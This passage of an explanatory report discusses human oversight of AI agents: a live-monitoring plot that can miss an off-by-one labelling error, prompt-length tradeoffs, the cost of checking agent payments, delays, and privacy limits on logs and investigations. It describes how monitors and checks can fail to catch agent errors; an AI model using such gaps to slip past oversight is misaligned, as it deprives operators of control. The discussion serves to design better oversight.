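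Such reviews can be slow. Passi and Singh cite another study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

The lead researcher described a plot of a walking fly's left and right front legs as useful for monitoring an agent live. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, so a scientist can quickly see if the analysis has gone badly wrong. But the plot can miss some errors. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them may attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot will still look plausible. The team examined its agents only after they had finished, so this example shows what someone might watch for but is not evidence of how well live monitoring works.

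An agent steered with a short prompt had to choose its own method and might choose badly, while a long prompt could give away so much of the method that the task no longer tested the agent. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run.

Passi and Singh conclude that users can't do all of the oversight alone, and that the companies that build and deploy agents have to provide usable records and the time and authority to intervene. Their examples come from one laboratory's test tasks, so they are better evidence of how each kind of oversight can fail than of how often it does.

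### Cost, delay and privacy

Checking everything would remove much of the benefit of using an agent, so its operator has to weigh the cost of each check against the loss it could prevent. Suppose each of the 1,000 invoices is for £4,800 and money sent to a thief cannot be recovered. Of the 100 payments with changed details, 18 went to thieves, so calling before paying would save an average of £864 per call. Of the 900 with matching details, one went to a thief, so a call would save about £5 on average, which may be less than the employee's time costs.

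The burden often falls on someone else, such as the merchant who has to build the receipt system and answer the phone. According to Rijo, Cloudflare, which provides security and other services to websites, has identified 14 problems with agents and argues that websites bear the burden of nearly all of them.

Delay is also a drawback. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built its new classifier. A one-day hold on every invoice would annoy honest suppliers, so it makes more sense to hold only payments to new or changed accounts.

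Checking only some of an agent's activities gives limited privacy protection, because the most sensitive activities may be the ones an investigator most wants to see. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are hiding from their employer. If several services can link the agent's requests, they may learn far more about that person than they would from ordinary web browsing.

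Keeping fewer records protects the user but can prevent an investigation. A provider that promises not to store a customer's prompts can't search them later for a canary. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest giving investigators only the detail they need, for example by removing names from records unless investigators show a compelling reason to see them.

Flanagan points out that a service can confirm an agent's authority to act without learning who granted it. For example, the furniture maker's bank could verify that the agent is allowed to pay this supplier up to £5,000 without knowing which employee forwarded the invoice.
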